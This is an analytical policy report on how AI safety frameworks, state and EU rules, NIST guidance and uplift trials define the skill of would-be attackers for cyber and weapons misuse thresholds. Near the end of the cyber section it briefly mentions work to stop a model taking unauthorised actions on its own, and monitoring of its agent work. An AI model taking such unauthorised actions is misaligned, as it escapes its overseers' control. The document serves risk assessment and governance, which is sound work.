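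Righetti finds the same effect on a larger scale. If only the STEM graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year, and if only their willingness rises to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. It is uncertain whether willingness would rise. Righetti notes that COVID-19 showed the world what an epidemic can do but does not appear to have made biological weapons more attractive to ISIS or al-Qaeda, though people acting alone may react differently.

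## What skill level is assumed for cyber attackers?

Most developers do not specify the attacker's skill in their thresholds for cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds of six member companies as of January, and only Amazon and Microsoft name a skill level. A likely reason is that an AI system can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, whereas a person still has to do the laboratory work for a biological weapon.

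### The current thresholds

The table gives four developers' wording. Meta has replaced its thresholds since the Forum's comparison, so its row comes from the newer framework.

| Threshold | Attacker's skill | What the model must make possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderate, such as an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations | Finding new, high-value software flaws and automating their exploitation | Other publicly available research or tools |
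| Google DeepMind | Not specified | High-impact attacks that add expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | Not specified | Break-ins, exploitation of unknown flaws, or fraud, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | The cost and time needed without frontier AI |
| OpenAI, High | Not specified | Removing bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Not specified |
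| OpenAI, Critical | None needed | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or carrying out a new kind of attack given only a general goal | No comparison |

Amazon assumes a better-trained attacker here than in its CBRN threshold, which covers anyone who is not an expert in the subject. An understanding of offensive operations is also more specific than a computing degree. A second-year computer security student may have more practice at breaking into systems than a web developer with ten years' experience. Since a more skilled user needs less help, a model could cross Amazon's threshold before it could help a beginner. However, the model must also automate the exploitation, and the more it automates, the less the attacker's training matters.

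Microsoft ranks cyber attackers by skill, much as it does for known biological threats. In January, its High level covered models that gave meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium-skilled attacker attempting a highly disruptive or destructive attack. A model could reach Critical by helping a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws, or a well-resourced expert use new strategies against well-protected targets. Of the six companies, only Microsoft explicitly included an expert attacker.

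Google DeepMind assumes CBRN attackers have low to medium resources but does not specify a level for cyber attackers. This can work in principle, because expected harm includes what everyone who might use the model would do with it. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate the effect on every kind of attacker, from amateurs to states, or choose a few without guidance. Google DeepMind does consider skilled attackers when deciding how well to protect a model from theft. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model with strong cyber abilities, but recommends no more security than for CBRN because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage.

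Meta writes that its threat scenarios distinguish between high- and low-skill attackers, but its published cyber scenarios do not specify the attacker's skill level. They describe the human work that AI would replace. One scenario concerns flaws that a team of human experts would take a month or more, on average, to find. The experts' time indicates how hard the flaws are to find, and the person using the model could have any level of skill.

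Meta's tests still contain an implicit attacker. Meta first gives the model simple hacking exercises and counts an exercise as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that stays below 75% in every category is rated "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and moves on to more realistic tests. For a single exercise with independent attempts, a model that succeeds only 13% of the time would reach 75%:

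1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75

This allowance is sensible for a patient attacker who can tell which attempt worked, but it would be too generous for an attack on a live target, where the first failure alerts the defenders. Meta's harder test partly corrects for this by requiring the model to compromise a whole simulated corporate network without setting off the standard alarms.

OpenAI does not specify a user at either level. Its separate governance framework describes the cyber risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which suggests a less skilled attacker. OpenAI's High threshold is broader, because a model could meet it by removing a bottleneck for experts without helping beginners. For example, the model could let an expert gang attack a hundred companies at once instead of five.

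### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to state which tools, skills and resources an attack requires. They should also state how capable the attackers are, from novices to *advanced persistent threat* groups (skilled, well-funded teams, often working for states). Each detailed scenario should identify the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and its likely impact. The Forum also wants developers to update these assumptions as criminals find new uses for AI.

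According to the Forum, companies are converging on two cyber thresholds. The first is a system that significantly helps people with limited cybersecurity expertise, and the second is a system that completes whole attacks without human intervention. The companies' wording supports the second more clearly than the first, because four of the six specify no skill level and the attacker Amazon describes already has some training. A company may describe its attackers in unpublished threat scenarios, but outsiders cannot check whether its tests match those scenarios.

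The Forum also notes that frameworks generally leave out highly skilled groups. These groups may gain less from AI and may pay more attention to international norms, but they could do the most harm. The Forum leaves open whether developers should worry more about the combined uplift to many novices or about uplift that lets a single attacker carry out a very large attack. A trial with students could reveal the first kind of uplift, but testing whether a model helps with an operation already near the limit of human ability would require specialists.

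### RAND's levels and SaferAI's risk models

RAND's operational capacity levels cover this whole range, from hobbyists' attempts (OC1) to leading cyber states' top-priority operations (OC5). The levels rate operations, not people, so the same state could run operations at different levels. They also combine skill with money, staff and determination, whereas the Common Criteria score expertise, time and equipment separately when rating attack potential.

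The French organisation SaferAI used the levels to compare how much AI helps different attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) treats an OC3 attacker as one whose operations reach OC3 at most. It models nine scenarios and estimates the yearly loss in dollars for each. The formula multiplies nearly the same factors as the added-harm model, from the number of attackers to the damage per success.

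To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps and multiplied the chances of completing them, on the assumption that an attack fails if any step fails. This gives a single difficult step a large effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack has five steps and a beginner has a 20% chance at each:

| Attacker | Chance at each step | Chance of completing the attack |
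|---|---|---|
| Beginner alone | 20% at all five | 0.03% |
| Beginner with AI that helps at four steps | 90% at four, 20% at one | 13% |
| Beginner with AI that helps at every step | 90% at all five | 59% |
| Expert alone | 80% at all five | 33% |
| Expert with AI that helps at every step | 90% at all five | 59% |

The beginner improves greatly in relative terms, but remains well behind the unaided expert until the AI can help with the last step. After that, the beginner and the expert do equally well.

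SaferAI's study starts from a baseline in which attackers get negligible benefit from AI, estimated mostly from records that predate AI's widespread use in attacks. It then examines how each part of the formula would change if attackers had full use of an AI system able to solve particular test problems. The problems come from Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The study compares the baseline with the best AI of October 2025 and with a hypothetical system that could solve every problem in both tests.

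Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks by OC3 groups on small companies. Nine of the 43 invited cybersecurity experts took part. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated the other eight scenarios after being prompted to answer as five different imaginary experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

| Attacker | Scenario | Change in expected loss with the AI of late 2025 |
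|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Fraud by deceptive email | Largest relative rise |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion | Rise |
| OC2 | Break-ins to obtain access to networks | Rise |
| OC3 | Attacks that overload online services | Rise |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small companies | Rise |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large companies | Fall |
| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure facilities | Rise |
| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure facilities | Rise |
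| OC5 | Espionage | Fall |

Apart from the large rise at OC1, the researchers found no clear link between an attacker's level and the uplift. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, while in others it mainly improved their chance of success or the damage they did. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor to the uplift, partly because more attempts raise the risk of police detection. The total number of attacks rose most for email fraud and data theft, both at the two lowest levels, which weakly suggests that less capable attackers gain most in volume.

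Skill may still matter, but in these scenarios the attacker's level changes together with the target and the type of attack. The OC1 attacker deceives people by email and the OC5 attacker steals state secrets, so a difference in uplift could come from the attacker, the victim or the method. Murray and colleagues make a similar point. To isolate the effect of skill, they would have to model the same attack on the same target by attackers at several levels.

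For two kinds of attack, they instead kept the attacker level the same and varied the size of the target. For ransomware, the number of OC3 attackers and of their successful attacks rose clearly against small companies but only slightly against large ones. This suggests that a target's defences can limit uplift as much as the attacker's ability does. For infrastructure, AI increased the number of OC4 attackers relatively more at large facilities than at small ones, but successful attacks rose less at the large facilities.

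The two decreases in the table may also be misleading. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time could mislead or hinder sophisticated attackers, which is plausible for a state agency with its own tools and habits. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline estimates. If a baseline includes a small chance of an enormous loss, a narrower range excludes that loss and lowers the average, even if AI hasn't made any attacker less effective.

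When human and simulated experts estimated the same scenario, their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans also expected much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. An error of that size in the other eight scenarios could easily change which attackers appear to gain most. The largest rise, in email fraud, is also uncertain because this fraud depends on deceiving people, an ability that neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests.

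The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. It is safer to conclude that nobody has yet shown that cyber uplift rises or falls steadily with skill. The study also predates September 2026, when OpenAI first rated a model Critical, so its results for the best AI of the time are weak evidence of what attackers could do with the best systems now.

### Grading tasks by the skill they need

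Evaluators can grade tasks by the skill they require instead of assuming a skill level for the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sorts cyber tasks by whether a person would need apprentice, practitioner or expert skills to complete them. If a model completes an expert task on its own, the evaluator learns that it can supply expert-level skill.

The skill level a task requires is different from the skill of the user. Suppose a model completes an expert-level task only if a specialist corrects it twice. It might save the specialist a week but leave a beginner stuck at the first mistake. Another model that completes the same task unaided could give both users the same result. A record of "expert task completed" would not distinguish the two models unless the evaluator also reported how much human help each one had.

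A low grade can also be misleading, because a model that can do only apprentice-level work might still help an expert cause more damage by doing hundreds of simple jobs and leaving the expert free for the difficult part.

The grades are approximate. Cybench measures difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve an exercise. This is useful, but some exercises take a long time because they are tedious, and the fastest team may be much more skilled than an ordinary professional. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so Murray and colleagues had a language model rank the benchmark's problems in four ways, combined the rankings, and checked part of the result against an expert's ranking.

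Test conditions also make a task easier than the real work it represents. The Frontier Model Forum points out that evaluators tell a model exactly what to look for in a hacking exercise, while a real attacker has to work out what is worth looking for. A model's training data may include published solutions, and simulated networks may have no defenders. A user relying on the model in a real attack would have to make up for these differences, which may take more skill than the grade suggests.

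### When the system supplies the skill

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. After more tests, OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1 and later released it as GPT-6 Astra.

A model can reach OpenAI's threshold in two ways. In the second, a person who wants to do harm gives the model a general goal and needs no technical knowledge. OpenAI measures what the model can do, not its uplift over a baseline, so the result does not fall when a rival releases a similar model.

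In terms of the added-harm model, an autonomous system gives everyone who uses it roughly the same chance of success, so the number of people who want to attack and can get and pay for the system matters much more. As an example with invented figures, suppose 10,000 beginners and 100 experts each make one attempt a year. Without AI, 0.1% of the beginners and 20% of the experts succeed, while anyone using the system has a 30% chance.

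| Situation | Successful beginners | Successful experts |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 20 |
| System available to everyone | 3,000 | 30 |
| Only 2% of beginners can afford it, but all experts can | About 70 | 30 |
| The developer also turns away 95% of those who can afford it | About 13 | About 20 |

In the second row, beginners cause nearly all the harm because there are so many of them. The price reduces their successes from 3,000 to about 70, and vetting removes most of the rest. None of these changes involves teaching anyone, so describing attackers only by their education would leave out the facts that determine the outcome for a system like this.

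This is the extreme case, and Astra may not fully match it. OpenAI's threshold refers to work "without human intervention", but the company describes Astra as not needing a person to guide "each step". A system could fit that description and still need a competent person to intervene occasionally. Providing the tools Astra needs may also take expertise, but one skilled person could set them up and share them so that many others could use the system without the same knowledge.

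In November, OpenAI released a related model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI's own researchers also used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity. Neither result shows what a beginner would have achieved with the same model and one sentence of instructions.

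OpenAI could test this by giving beginners and experts the same system and the same goal in a closed environment. A framework would still need to specify the assumed user's skill level if the experts did much better, but not if both groups did equally well.

For now, OpenAI controls who can use its strongest cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber features. GPT-6 Cyber is available only to vetted customers doing authorised security work. Many of these customers are presumably highly skilled, so OpenAI is giving its most powerful tools to the people who would count as most dangerous under an expert threshold. This is reasonable if vetting is good evidence of honest intent, but less reassuring if a criminal can steal a customer's account, because the thief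 would then need very little skill to use the tools.

Vetting also assumes that the danger comes from a customer. Axios reported that OpenAI designed its extra safety work on Astra to stop malicious users and to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions on its own. When the model acts on its own, there is no malicious user whose skill, money or intent an assessor could describe. OpenAI announced in August that it was monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and testing, when the model had no outside customers. Constantin reported that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

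## Do laws and public bodies set a skill level?

The main American and European texts mostly let companies choose what skill level to assume in a malicious user. The exception was an American executive order of October 2023, which named "non-experts". President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Two American states have since passed laws. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York rewrote its RAISE Act this year through the New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*. The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Federal guidance is still only a draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), numbered AI 800-1. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and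 Innovation.

| Text | User's skill | Level of help | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2023 | "Non-experts", for CBRN weapons only | Substantially lowers barriers | Serious risk to security, the economy or public health | Revoked |
| SB 53 | Not specified | "Expert-level" for CBRN weapons | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | In force |
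| RAISE Act | Not specified | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| EU code | "Malicious actors", with no skill level | Significantly lowers barriers or increases impact | Harm on a large scale | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 800-1 | The developer chooses | Any help that adds to the risk | Harm to public safety | Voluntary draft |

### The order's non-experts

The 2023 order used the word "non-experts" in its definition of the large models it covered. The U.S. AI Safety Institute reprints the definition in a footnote. A model qualified if it was very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use CBRN weapons. The definition doesn't specify who counts as a non-expert, so an evaluator could have tested school leavers or physicists who had never studied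 biology.

The definition also included non-experts only as an example. A model that helped only experts could still have qualified if the task was dangerous enough, and the order's example for cyberattacks included no user. The definition also covered models that someone could easily modify to reach the same performance, so removable safeguards would not have exempted a model.

### California's "expert-level assistance"

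SB 53 uses the phrase "expert-level assistance" in its definition of catastrophic risk. For CBRN weapons, the definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute materially to a single incident with the casualties or damage in the table. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing the weapon.

The California Legislature did not define "expert-level". The phrase most naturally means help as good as an expert would give, but it could also mean help advanced enough for an expert to need. A clear explanation of basic laboratory technique might meet the first standard but could not meet the second. Gupta and colleagues defined a similar phrase for their trial by comparing the model with a teacher who has a relevant doctorate and experience in explaining technical subjects to non-experts. A developer could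 use this definition for SB 53, but would still have to assume a skill level for the user, because an explanation that suits a non-expert differs from one that suits a specialist.

SB 53 sets a baseline more clearly than it sets a skill level. It excludes information that the public can already get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, so another developer's chatbot doesn't count as an existing source. The exclusion works well for facts, which an assessor can look up in a textbook, but is harder to apply to advice about why one person's experiment failed, since no published page answers exactly that question. It's also unclear whether a web page that a chatbot wrote counts as an existing source.

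The definition in California's SB 53 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This part of the definition would probably cover a system that attacks a hospital network after one instruction, but probably not a model that guides a beginner through the same attack step by step, because the beginner is supervising the work. SB 53 doesn't specify how much checking by the attacker counts as meaningful. Its definition for cyberattacks is therefore closer to OpenAI's Critical threshold than to any threshold based on uplift to a person.

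### What a developer must show

The main duties under SB 53 concern disclosure. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not require developers to run a trial with people or prove that their models are useless to novices.

Such a company must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, and it must follow that framework. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A company could comply whether it assumes that the malicious user is a novice or a well-funded team.

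California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. This gives companies a reason to be vague about the user they assume. A promise to run a trial with biology graduates who have six months and $50,000 is much easier to break than a promise to consider "novices", because the attorney general can check whether the trial took place.

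Two other rules limit this vagueness a little. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule would presumably apply if the company replaced its assumed user with a much less capable one. A company may redact passages to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

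The framework that California enforces may also differ from a company's best-known safety policy. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. An attack that killed 60 people would exceed California's casualty figure but be far less severe than Anthropic's examples. Anthropic may therefore find that a model has not crossed one of the company's own thresholds, but the model could still pose a catastrophic risk under California law.

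### New York's change of wording

New York's frontier AI law originally focused on outcomes. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, the original bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from certain scenarios, such as someone creating or using a CBRN weapon, but the bill's summary mentions no minimum quality of help. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended law replaced "critical harm" with California's definition of catastrophic risk.

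The new wording lowers the casualty figure but adds a requirement that the help be expert-level, so it can miss users who need very little help. Suppose a skilled chemist lacks one simple fact, gets it from a mediocre model, and kills 120 people with a weapon that would otherwise have failed. The original wording could have covered this case, because the model materially enabled the harm. Under the new wording, the developer could argue that the assistance was not expert-level.

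New York also requires more detail than California. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it defines and assesses its thresholds. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law and may consider requiring further information from developers, so it could plausibly ask them to describe the malicious user they assume. Repeated violations carry penalties of up to $3 million.

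### The EU's malicious actors

Companies can use the EU code to show that they meet the AI Act's obligations for the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories must always assess certain risks, including CBRN attacks. Under the code, this risk includes making it significantly easier for malicious actors to obtain or use such weapons, and significantly increasing the harm those actors could do.

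The first concern best fits a novice and the second an expert, but the code does not specify a level of education for either. Signatories define and justify their own risk tiers, so they could use a threshold for novices, one for expert teams, or both.

### NIST's threat profiles

The draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute doesn't choose a user either, but it asks developers to choose one before they train the model. They should write *threat profiles* that identify who might misuse the model, the tasks this person would have to complete, how the model could help with each, and the harm that might follow. An appendix on chemical and biological weapons separates states from other attackers and gives three examples of the latter:

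- a lone actor or small group with limited expertise and resources;
- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a doctorate or equivalent experience;
- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possible access to facilities.

Developers can then rate each attacker's scientific and laboratory experience, time, access to materials, and ability to use AI models. That ability includes getting around safeguards and training a model further on private data. Two biologists with the same doctorate could have different profiles if only one can modify a model. The draft also advises developers to match the participants in an uplift study to the profile being tested.

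The draft federal guidance's baseline, unlike California's, counts existing AI models among attackers' tools. The guidance concerns the risk a model adds to what attackers could already do, so a company whose rival has already released an equally capable model could report little added risk. But the company could not use the rival's model to claim California's exclusion for public information.

The institute expected government agencies to help choose the assumed malicious user because agencies have information about real attackers that companies lack. It suggested that agencies could supply suitable threat profiles. It also said companies might usefully publish broad categories of attacker, but advised more care with detailed profiles.

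All of this guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second draft until March 15, 2025. The draft cites the 2023 order, which no longer applies, as part of its basis.

### Expert answers that non-experts cannot use

The texts differ most when a model's answers are good but its users can't act on them. Suppose specialists rate a model's answers as equal to an expert's. In a trial, 100 non-experts use the model for a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of the work on a weapon, and they do no better than 100 others with a search engine. The trial by Gupta and colleagues produced a similar split between instruction and uplift, though it used written plans instead of a laboratory task.

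| Text | Probable treatment of the model | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2023 | The example about non-experts would not apply | Whether the participants represented non-experts in general |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The help looks expert-level, but catastrophic risk also depends on the likely harm | Whether help counts if its recipient cannot use it |
| EU code | Barriers for these users have not clearly fallen, but more skilled attackers might do more harm | Which malicious actors to test |
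| NIST AI 800-1 | Low added risk for one profile, with other profiles still to assess | How much added risk is too much |

Under the two state laws, the trial helps the developer argue that the participants would be unlikely to cause mass casualties, but it doesn't show the same for everyone else. The laws cover expert-level assistance to any recipient, so a graduate or a specialist from a neighbouring field who could use the answers would still matter. The developer would need some evidence about these people before it could reasonably conclude there was no foreseeable and material risk. Neither law gives a probability at which a risk becomes material.

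If the threshold in the developer's own framework covers only uplift to novices, the company could report that the model had not crossed it. But if it published the novice trial and left out the specialists' ratings, the attorney general might argue that the summary was misleading. Publishing both results would be safer and much more useful to readers.

Under the draft federal guidance, the trial would usually count for more than the ratings, because the trial measures what people can accomplish. But the draft also advises evaluators to look closely at the best performers. An unchanged average could hide two of the 100 participants who succeeded only because of the model, and those two might resemble a real attacker more than the other 98.

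### Who decides when the law does not

At present the developer usually sets the skill level, since both state laws refer to thresholds the developer uses. A court could eventually have to interpret "expert-level assistance", but it could do so without choosing a standard user. The California Legislature wrote that the public needs "standardized, and objective reporting", but without a standard user, companies can all file the required summaries while assuming different skill levels.

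California's annual review may not fix this. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the phrase about expert-level assistance. New York's office has a wider remit, because its annual reports from 2028 must include any changes to the law that it recommends.

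A 2026 New York State Legislature bill, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would go further by requiring the office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 1, 2028. The office would have to consider industry practice and national and international standards, which currently assume several different malicious users. A separate New York State Legislature bill provides for rules on third-party verifiers, and the office would update those rules as scientific understanding of catastrophic risk changes.

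Anthropic wants third parties to judge developers' safety arguments, and suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this voluntarily until governments set up a system. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. Verdicts would be comparable only if countries also agreed on which user to assume. Two auditors could apply the same standard of evidence and correctly reach opposite conclusions if one assumed a novice and the other an expert team.

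## How do studies decide who may stand in for the assumed user?

A framework or a law can leave the assumed user vague, but researchers running a trial must accept or reject each volunteer. They can do this with a *floor* and a *ceiling*, the least and the most training a person may have and still take part as a non-expert. For example, Gupta and colleagues published both limits in the July 2026 study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights. They defined a non-expert as someone with "some, albeit minimal, technical education or training" in a relevant science, then set limits for each kind of weapon.

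| Domain | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished major or minor in chemistry or a related field, or equivalent experience |
| Biological | One completed college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science | An unfinished major or minor in biology or a related field, or equivalent experience |
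| Radiological | One completed college-level course that covers radiation | An unfinished major or minor in physics or a related field, with some coursework on radiation or nuclear science |
| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

A major is the main subject of an American degree, and a minor is a secondary one. "College-level" includes Advanced Placement courses taken at school, so an able 18-year-old could qualify. Courses in anatomy, nutrition or ecology did not count towards the minimum biology requirement. Experience from a job or hobby counted towards the upper limit on expertise, so a laboratory technician without a degree might have been too expert to take part.

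The nuclear trial had no minimum training requirement because introductory nuclear physics teaches little about weapons. Its scenario was about smuggling material, which no standard course covers, so the researchers grouped people with no training and people with a little together.

These limits are narrower than Amazon's own threshold for non-experts. That threshold would cover an economics professor who has never studied biology and, on an ordinary reading, a biology graduate. The biology trial would exclude the professor for knowing too little biology and the graduate for knowing too much.

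### Six people and two definitions

The table compares the limits of Amazon's biology trial with Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which gives an undergraduate STEM degree as its example of a basic technical background. The six people in it are hypothetical, and the verdicts are interpretations of the two texts.

| Person | Eligible for Amazon's biology trial? | Fits Anthropic's wording? |
|---|---|---|
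| Adult with no science since school | No, below the floor | No |
| Student with one college course in cell biology | Yes | Unclear, since the example is a whole degree |
| Engineering graduate with no college biology | No, below the floor | Yes |
| Biology graduate | No, above the ceiling | Yes |
| Doctoral student in biology | No, above the ceiling | Unclear, since this is more than a first degree |
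| Leading specialist | No, above the ceiling | No |

Nobody in the table clearly fits both definitions. Amazon found no material uplift in biology, but Anthropic could not use that result to show that a model is below CB-1, because the trial excluded the biology graduate and the engineer. Graduates might have gained more or less than the participants did.

The gap is smaller for some people than the table suggests. A biology student became ineligible on graduating, and the engineer needed only one suitable course to qualify. Eligibility also depended on the weapon, so the biology graduate, who was too expert for the biology trial, could have joined the nuclear one as a non-expert.

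### How the Amazon trial worked

The researchers invited more than 7,000 people through professors, university mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered and answered questions about their courses, affiliations and experience with language models. The researchers checked each registration by hand and ended up with 527 usable "red teams" (people who play the attacker).

Each participant received a scenario that specified many details that frameworks leave open. Participants played a lone attacker with $7,500 in three domains and a smuggler with $75,000 in the nuclear domain. A profile of about a page described the character's life and motives, and participants wrote their plans in the first person. They actually had the assumed user's schooling but were only acting out the money and motive.

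| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised it with the model |
| Control only | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Did not take part |
| Treatment only | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

This design measures two kinds of uplift. *Generative uplift* is the model's effect on plans written from scratch, so the researchers compared the treatment group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups. *Revisionist uplift* is the model's effect on an existing plan, so they compared the crossover group's second version with its first. No group spent four more hours revising a plan without the model, so some of the improvement between versions could have come from the extra time.

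Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security scored each plan after facilitators removed remarks that would have revealed whether the author had used the model. If two scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 or more percentage points on an estimate of likelihood, another expert scored the plan.

A gain counted as *material uplift* only if it was at least a tenth of the measure's range (ten percentage points for a likelihood), remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and appeared in both generative and revisionist uplift. A model that improved new plans by 15 points and revised plans by 8 would therefore fail.

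Only the radiological domain passed the threshold, and Gupta and colleagues describe it as "slightly above". In the chemical domain, the model improved the non-scientific parts of plans that participants revised, but not the science. In at least one domain, generative and revisionist scores changed significantly in opposite directions, so a trial with only one of these comparisons could have been misleading.

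Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The group sizes add up to 531, not 527. The paper calls the 527 "red teams" in one place and "participants" in another, but these counts would differ if any team had more than one member. It lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which makes 78, but gives a total of 67. The difference would be explained if the 11 radiological and 11 nuclear experts were the same people, and the text notes that the two panels were largely the same.

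A more serious discrepancy is that an appendix calls the study a randomised controlled trial, in which people are given the model at random, but the description of the method mentions no random assignment. It mentions only an attempt to balance the groups by experience with language models. If the groups differed in ability or effort, some of the measured generative uplift, or its absence, could be due to those differences rather than to the model.

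### Do the reasons for exclusion hold up?

Gupta and colleagues excluded untrained people because they could not act on the model's guidance and would meet obstacles at every stage. This reason is odd in one respect, since participants only had to write plans, not act on them. But the exclusion makes the written scores somewhat more meaningful. An untrained person with a good model might have written an impressive plan that they could never carry out, and a high score for it would overstate the danger.

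The skill floor is weaker as a claim about who is dangerous, because an attacker with a year to prepare could easily cross it by taking one course. It may also be too high for later models that are better at explaining and troubleshooting. Including a small group of people below it would have tested the assumption in the three domains that had a floor.

The researchers capped participants' skill for two main reasons. They argued that people with medium or high skill can already plan or carry out an attack, so including them would inflate the measured uplift. They also argued that safety frameworks mostly concern people who gain a new ability from the model, which excludes experts.

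The claim about existing ability is plausible for a leading specialist but doubtful for a new graduate. In Righetti's central estimates, STEM graduates have little chance of laboratory success without AI, but they account for the largest share of the risk that a much better model would add. Amazon's ceiling excluded graduates with biology degrees, the best prepared of this group, from the biology trial.

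The worry about inflated uplift seems to be the wrong way round. In a trial with a fair comparison group, skilled people appear on both sides and their existing ability cancels out. If they gain less from the model, they lower the average. Suppose that 80 beginners gain 10 percentage points each and 20 specialists gain 2:

(80 × 10 + 20 × 2) / 100 = 8.4

The beginners alone would barely reach Amazon's ten-point requirement, but the mixed group would miss it. This is a good reason not to pool beginners and specialists, but researchers could still test both and report the results separately.

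Amazon's argument about newly enabled people is sound for its own threshold, which concerns only non-experts. Critics can answer that help to experts is a separate danger, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have separate thresholds for it. Amazon's argument therefore justifies excluding experts from this trial, but not from all of a company's testing.

A company that adds a separate trial for experts can still miss people with intermediate training. Microsoft's experts have doctoral-level education, and the "non-experts" in Anthropic's biological and chemical trials of Mythos 5 had doctorates. If a company combined either group with participants who met Amazon's education limit, it would test people without a degree and people with a doctorate, but nobody whose highest degree in the subject was a bachelor's or master's.

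### Volunteers are not attackers

Even well-chosen limits on who may take part only settle what participants have studied. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a study led by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. The interviews covered 16 trials, seven of which concerned misuse. The interviewees explained that researchers cannot recruit real attackers and instead use students, professionals or specialists, whose motives, incentives and constraints are different.

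An attacker's motive is hard to imitate in a study because volunteers can go home when they get bored, whereas a determined attacker may try again for months. Researchers can pay for good results, but *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that payment can attract people who approach the task differently because of the money. Payment also must not be so high that it becomes coercive. Paskov and colleagues add that rewarding participants to make them try harder also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat by using AI.

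Participants also differ from real attackers in time and money. The plans in the Amazon trial took six to ten hours, whereas a real attacker might have weeks or months. The researchers told the graders to allow for this and not to mark down short notes if the participant could probably have supplied the detail, but graders can't know what a participant would have learned with more time. The $7,500 was hypothetical, so no participant had to raise it or risk losing it on a failed attempt.

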